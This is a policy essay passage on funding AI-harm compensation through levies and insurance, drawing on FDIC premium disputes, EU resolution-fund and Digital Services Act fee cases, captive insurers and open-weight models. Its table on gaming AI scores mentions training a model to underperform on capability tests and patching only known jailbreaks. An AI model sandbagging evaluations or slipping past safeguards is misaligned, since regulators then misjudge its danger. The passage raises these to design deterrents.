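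Sharp thresholds make disputes worse. Provident Bank's figure for uninsured deposits was revised from $4.89 billion to $5.29 billion, above the $5 billion threshold for the assessment. Because the first $5 billion was exempt, the bank would owe about $770,000 over two years at the final rates. If crossing the threshold had made all its uninsured deposits chargeable, it would have owed about $14 million and had far more reason to dispute the figure.

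### Gaming an AI score

Each type of AI measure is open to a similar manoeuvre:

| Measure | How a developer could game it | Warning sign | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | Record training as customer service, or buy computing through an affiliate | Spending does not match chip use | Group-wide accounts, checked against suppliers' bills |
| Revenue or usage | Include AI free in another product | AI revenue falls while use rises | A standard price for each unit of use |
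| Capability tests | Submit a weaker version, or train the model to do badly | Outside users get better results | Testing internal models, with extra training to reveal hidden abilities |
| Safeguard tests | Block only the attacks that testers used last time | Old attacks fail but new ones work quickly | New attacks in every test |
| Security checks | Turn on protections just before an inspection | Gaps in the access records | Unannounced visits and continuous records |
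| Incident counts | Monitor less, or classify failures as minor | Victims report failures that the developer did not | Penalties for concealment, and no charge for prompt reports |

Developers have a commercial reason to make their models look capable. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 specially tuned for conversation in a popular chatbot ranking, rather than the version it released. A levy would reverse that incentive for dangerous abilities. A developer that advertised its model as excellent at finding software flaws would struggle to convince a regulator that the model was poor at hacking, but no developer advertises a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

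Suppose developer B, from the invented scorecard, blocks the particular attacks that the testers use. The testers now need 16 hours instead of 8 to get past its safeguards, which lowers B's risk factor from 1.5 to 1.2 and saves it $6 million a year. Criminals who use other attacks can still get past the safeguards as quickly as before.

If the regulator has only a one-in-four chance of discovering this, making B repay the $6 million is a weak deterrent, since the expected repayment is $1.5 million. To make gaming unprofitable, the penalty on discovery would have to be at least $24 million, four times the saving. American law lets the FDIC fine a bank up to $1 million or 1% of its assets a day, whichever is less, for knowingly or recklessly filing false reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Katie Porter complained that the FDIC had merely sent a reminder about the uninsured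 deposits.

Slow audits weaken deterrence too. From 2012 to 2014, Bank of America reported its exposure to each trading partner or borrower without adding its exposure to the rest of that company's corporate group. Under this method, a bank owed $4 billion by a parent company and $6 billion by that parent's subsidiaries would report an exposure of $4 billion instead of $10 billion. This lowered Bank of America's risk score, and after a 2016 audit the FDIC billed it $1.12 billion.

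In April 2025 a federal judge ordered Bank of America to pay the FDIC $540 million in underpaid premiums, plus interest. The FDIC could not recover the rest because it had missed the three-year deadline to sue over those payments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank of America to pay FDIC $540M for allegedly underpaid premiums* (2025). The bank argued that it had followed the accounting meaning of "consolidated", but the judge found the FDIC's rule unambiguous. An AI levy would need an equally careful definition of a company group, and a longer deadline for recovering money that developers underpaid because of incorrect reports.

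### Why captives would defeat compulsory cover

A developer could also satisfy an insurance requirement without transferring any risk, by buying the policy from a captive, an insurance subsidiary it owns. Suppose it pays the captive $150 million a year. If the captive doubles the premium because of poor safety, the extra $150 million stays within the group, and any profit eventually returns to the parent. The captive also has little reason to hire strict inspectors, and it could hardly refuse to insure its owner if refusing would close the owner's business.

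This is why Trout would bar "pure captives". A ban would also have to cover fronting, in which an independent insurer issues the policy but passes nearly all the risk back to the captive through reinsurance. The regulator could detect this by asking who would ultimately pay a claim, and could require the independent insurer to keep a substantial share of each loss.

A captive insurer with enough safe assets could still help compensate victims. Like a bond, it would set money aside, but no independent party would price the risk.

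### Explaining a charge without revealing rivals' secrets

A developer that receives a large bill is entitled to know why, but if the bill depends on its competitors' scores, a full explanation could reveal their secrets. European courts have dealt with this problem in disputes over the Single Resolution Fund, which helps pay for the orderly rescue or closure of failing banks.

Banks in the euro area and other participating countries built up the fund through yearly contributions. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, set the total and divided most of it according to each bank's size and risk. It measured size mainly by a bank's liabilities, excluding its own capital and insured deposits, and adjusted for risk with a multiplier of between 0.8 and 1.5. To calculate the multiplier, the board ranked banks on measures such as capital and sorted them into groups, or "bins", so a bank's score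 depended on confidential information about other banks.

Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German bank, challenged its 2017 contribution. In September 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the charge and found parts of the underlying regulation unlawful, partly because the bank could not check the calculation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment in July 2021. It held that the duty to give reasons must be balanced against business secrecy, so a bank need not be able to verify every figure.

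But the Court of Justice annulled the bank's charge because the board could have disclosed more, such as the boundaries of each bin, without exposing individual banks. The court left the charge in force for up to six months so that the board could replace it. In December 2023 the General Court also annulled several banks' 2021 contributions because the board had not properly explained how it set the year's total.

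Anonymity would be much harder to preserve among a handful of AI developers. In the earlier example, B has a weighted exposure of 45 and pays $15 billion of a $20 billion bill, or three-quarters, so the total weighted exposure must be 60. That leaves 15 for C, the only other payer. If B knows that C's exposure base is 20, it can work out that C's risk factor is 0.75.

A fixed scale, like the FDIC's formulas, avoids this because each developer's rate depends only on its own results. If the regulator has to divide a fixed total, it could let each developer's outside lawyers and technical experts examine rivals' data under a court order, without sharing it with their client. The regulator should also publish the scoring rules and weights in advance, but it could keep the test questions secret until it retires them, to make gaming harder.

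### The EU's fees for large platforms

The EU has also had trouble with a charge based on size alone. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. The European Commission (2023) set out a fee that rises with each service's number of EU users, up to 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income. A provider with $10 billion of net income pays at most $5 million. A similar cap on an AI levy would exempt any developer that made no profit, however dangerous its models were.

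The Commission counted users with data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). It described its method in annexes to the individual bills. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general regulation made under powers granted by the law.

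The companies still had to pay. The judges found no error in that obligation and kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final. The Commission appealed in the Meta case on 20 November 2025, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that eleven cases about these fees were pending at the end of March 2026, including challenges by Google, Amazon and Zalando. The fees levied in 2025 came to only €54.8 million, and every provider paid on time. *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the challenges were still pending in August, and that the uncertainty also affects smaller services because 45 million users is the threshold for direct supervision.

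A regulator could reduce this risk by setting out how the AI levy is calculated in a general regulation, after public consultation, and using individual bills only to apply that method. Requiring developers to pay while they appeal would protect the fund, provided that those who won received refunds with interest.

### What American courts would allow

In June 2025, the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* removed one serious obstacle to a federal levy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet services for groups such as poor households and rural areas. Congress set neither a rate nor a maximum amount. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the programme needs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the rate each quarter. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued unsuccessfully that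 Congress had given away its power to tax.

The court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Congress had said whom the programme should serve, what kinds of service it should support, and that the money should be "sufficient". The majority read that word as both a minimum and a maximum, since the FCC could not raise more than the programme needed. The private company's role was lawful because it only advised the FCC, which made the final decision.

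Congress could therefore probably let an agency set an AI levy without naming a rate, if the law defined who pays, which losses the fund covers and how much money the fund needs. A charge meant only to discourage danger would have no funding target to limit it, so it would be safer for Congress to specify a maximum rate or a method for calculating the expected harm.

Private evaluators could recommend scores, but the agency would need real power to reject them. A mutual that set compulsory charges for its members' competitors without agency review would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. A developer that buys insurance from a company it chooses is in a different position, because the price is part of a contract.

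States set their own limits on regulatory charges. In California, a charge that exceeds the reasonable cost of regulation generally counts as a tax and needs approval from two-thirds of each house of the legislature.

The Bank of America case also tested whether a scorecard based on expert opinion is lawful. The bank argued that the FDIC had relied on the "personal views" of a few employees about which banks were risky. The judge in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Bank of America, N.A* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) said the law required a reasoned connection between the evidence and the formula, not a perfect measure. Congress had let the FDIC consider any factor it found relevant to the risk of loss.

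The decision is encouraging for an AI regulator, but the FDIC had checked its experts' rankings against actual bank failures. An AI regulator could not do this for catastrophes, though it could test whether its scores predicted smaller failures and publish the results. The decision also came from a single trial judge, so other courts need not follow it.

### Pressure to charge less

A developer that loses in court can still lobby for a lower levy. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year, and the government halves the levy. Each developer saves $10 million a year, enough to pay for a substantial lobbying campaign. The fund loses $50 million a year, but that is only about 15 cents for each American, which gives few people a reason to organize against the cut.

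Lobbying for lower charges is easiest before any disaster, when a growing fund looks like idle money and nobody can point to a victim. Most American banks paid no premiums for a decade once the deposit insurance fund was full, and governments have weakened or dropped several environmental bond rules after industry objected. An AI levy could face this pressure for longer, because decades might pass without a catastrophe even if the risk were high.

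Signs of undercharging would include rates that fell while the evidence of danger stayed the same, and repeated temporary exemptions. The law could set a minimum rate that the regulator cannot waive. It could also require the regulator to publish the industry's average score and rate each year. An outside auditor could rescore a sample of developers. If the regulator's scores were consistently lower than the auditor's, legislators would have evidence of undercharging before a disaster happened.

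The regulator also needs people who can challenge a developer's experts, and fee income doesn't provide them immediately. The European Commission, which charges large platforms fees for supervision under the Digital Services Act, hired 80 people in 2025 to enforce the Act, but later than planned. Fee-funded supervision used the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, two-thirds of them on contracts rather than in permanent or temporary official posts. The Commission spent €15.7 million less than it had forecast and will take the surplus into account when estimating its costs for 2027.

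An AI regulator might need fewer people, because there are fewer developers. Twenty assessors for each of five developers would cost about €24 million a year, based on the Commission's average cost of about €238,000 per official, including overheads. Hiring them would be harder than funding the posts, since leading AI researchers can earn far more in industry. Staff might also be lenient with a developer they hoped to work for. Higher pay and a waiting period before taking such a job would help, though a long one could deter good applicants.

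Numbers would not be enough without access. METR, for example, did not get to try Anthropic's unreleased models. A regulator should have a legal right to test such models and read internal records, so that its work does not depend on a developer's goodwill.

### An agency, an insurer or a mutual

Weil favors letting insurers assess developers mainly because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which was backed in 1894 by fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned down, to test electrical equipment. An insurer could also hire specialists at market salaries. Weil thinks the government would need little AI expertise, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

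Weil also suggests adjusting premiums as a developer's activities change. Insurers do this for workplace injuries by charging an employer according to its estimated payroll, then correcting the bill when they know the actual figure. The same method would stop an AI developer from saving money by underestimating how much computing power it would use.

But insurers can face pressure to undercharge too. Trout notes that critics have found examples of insurers underpricing risk to gain market share. If claims were rare, an insurer's managers could collect bonuses for years before a loss exposed the underpricing. Insurers also could not pay for the largest disasters, so Weil would make them disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. That oversight would require government expertise, which Weil hopes to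 avoid needing elsewhere.

A mutual such as the one Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose would have less reason to cut prices if it were the industry's only insurer. Its members would understand the technology and would lose money if it undercharged a reckless rival. But they would also share an interest in keeping everyone's premiums low. If the mutual could pay only $2 billion of a $20 billion loss, its members would bear a tenth of the loss through the mutual, and the public might bear most of the rest.

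An agency is the most exposed to elections and lobbying, but it has no customers to lose and can consider harm that no private company could pay for. It is probably the best choice to set the charge for the largest losses. An insurer or mutual is better placed to price losses it can afford, because it has a reason to be accurate when its own money is at stake. Using both would also let each check the other.

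### Developers in other countries

A country that charged only domestic developers would put them at a disadvantage and give them a reason to move. A levy could instead apply to any company that offers powerful models to customers in the country. The Digital Services Act similarly charges platforms for their EU users, wherever their parent companies are based.

Worldwide compute spending would be a poor base for the charge if several countries imposed one, because each would be charging for the same spending. If a developer spent $10 billion a year on compute and five countries each charged 20 basis points on the whole amount, it would pay $20 million to each, or $100 million in total. If each country charged only for its share of the developer's usage, a country with 10% of the usage would collect $2 million. But a model used mostly abroad could still cause great harm at home, so countries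 would need to agree on how to share the money collected as well as how to divide the charge.

If foreign developers refused to admit inspectors, the regulator could treat any protection it could not verify as missing, and apply the same rule to domestic companies. It could also make local sales and hosting conditional on payment, and require that payment in advance, because it would be hard to collect money from abroad after a disaster. None of these measures would work against a foreign developer with no customers or assets in the country.

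### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer cannot count all the users, stop misuse or recall the model. A yearly charge based on usage would miss much of the risk, so a charge at release makes more sense.

If a developer publishes a model, the regulator should test it after trying to remove its safeguards, as a malicious user would. Protections against theft would earn no credit, because anyone could obtain the model. On the invented scorecard, publishing C's model would raise both its safeguards score and its security score to 100, which would increase C's risk factor from 0.75 to about 1.79 and its yearly charge from $15 million to nearly $36 million. To set a one-off release charge, the regulator would also have to estimate how long the model would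 remain dangerous.

The same formula would penalize a university that published a harmless model, so the charge should apply only above a threshold of dangerous ability. Open models also help outside researchers find flaws and let small companies compete, and the developers who release these models may earn nothing from them.

The extra harm also depends on what people can already download. If a new model's expected harm is $20 million, but existing models would enable $16 million of it anyway, its release adds only $4 million. Charging for the added harm is fairer in principle, but it would reward developers for waiting until someone else had released a similar model. It would also make the charge depend on foreign releases that the regulator could not control.

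When a foreign developer publishes a model and sells nothing locally, the regulator could charge the cloud companies that host copies for customers. These companies can measure usage and watch for abuse, but people who run copies on their own machines would remain outside the scheme. If the fund compensated victims of those copies, other developers or taxpayers would have to pay for a risk they did not create. Excluding those victims would leave some people harmed by an AI disaster with no compensation.
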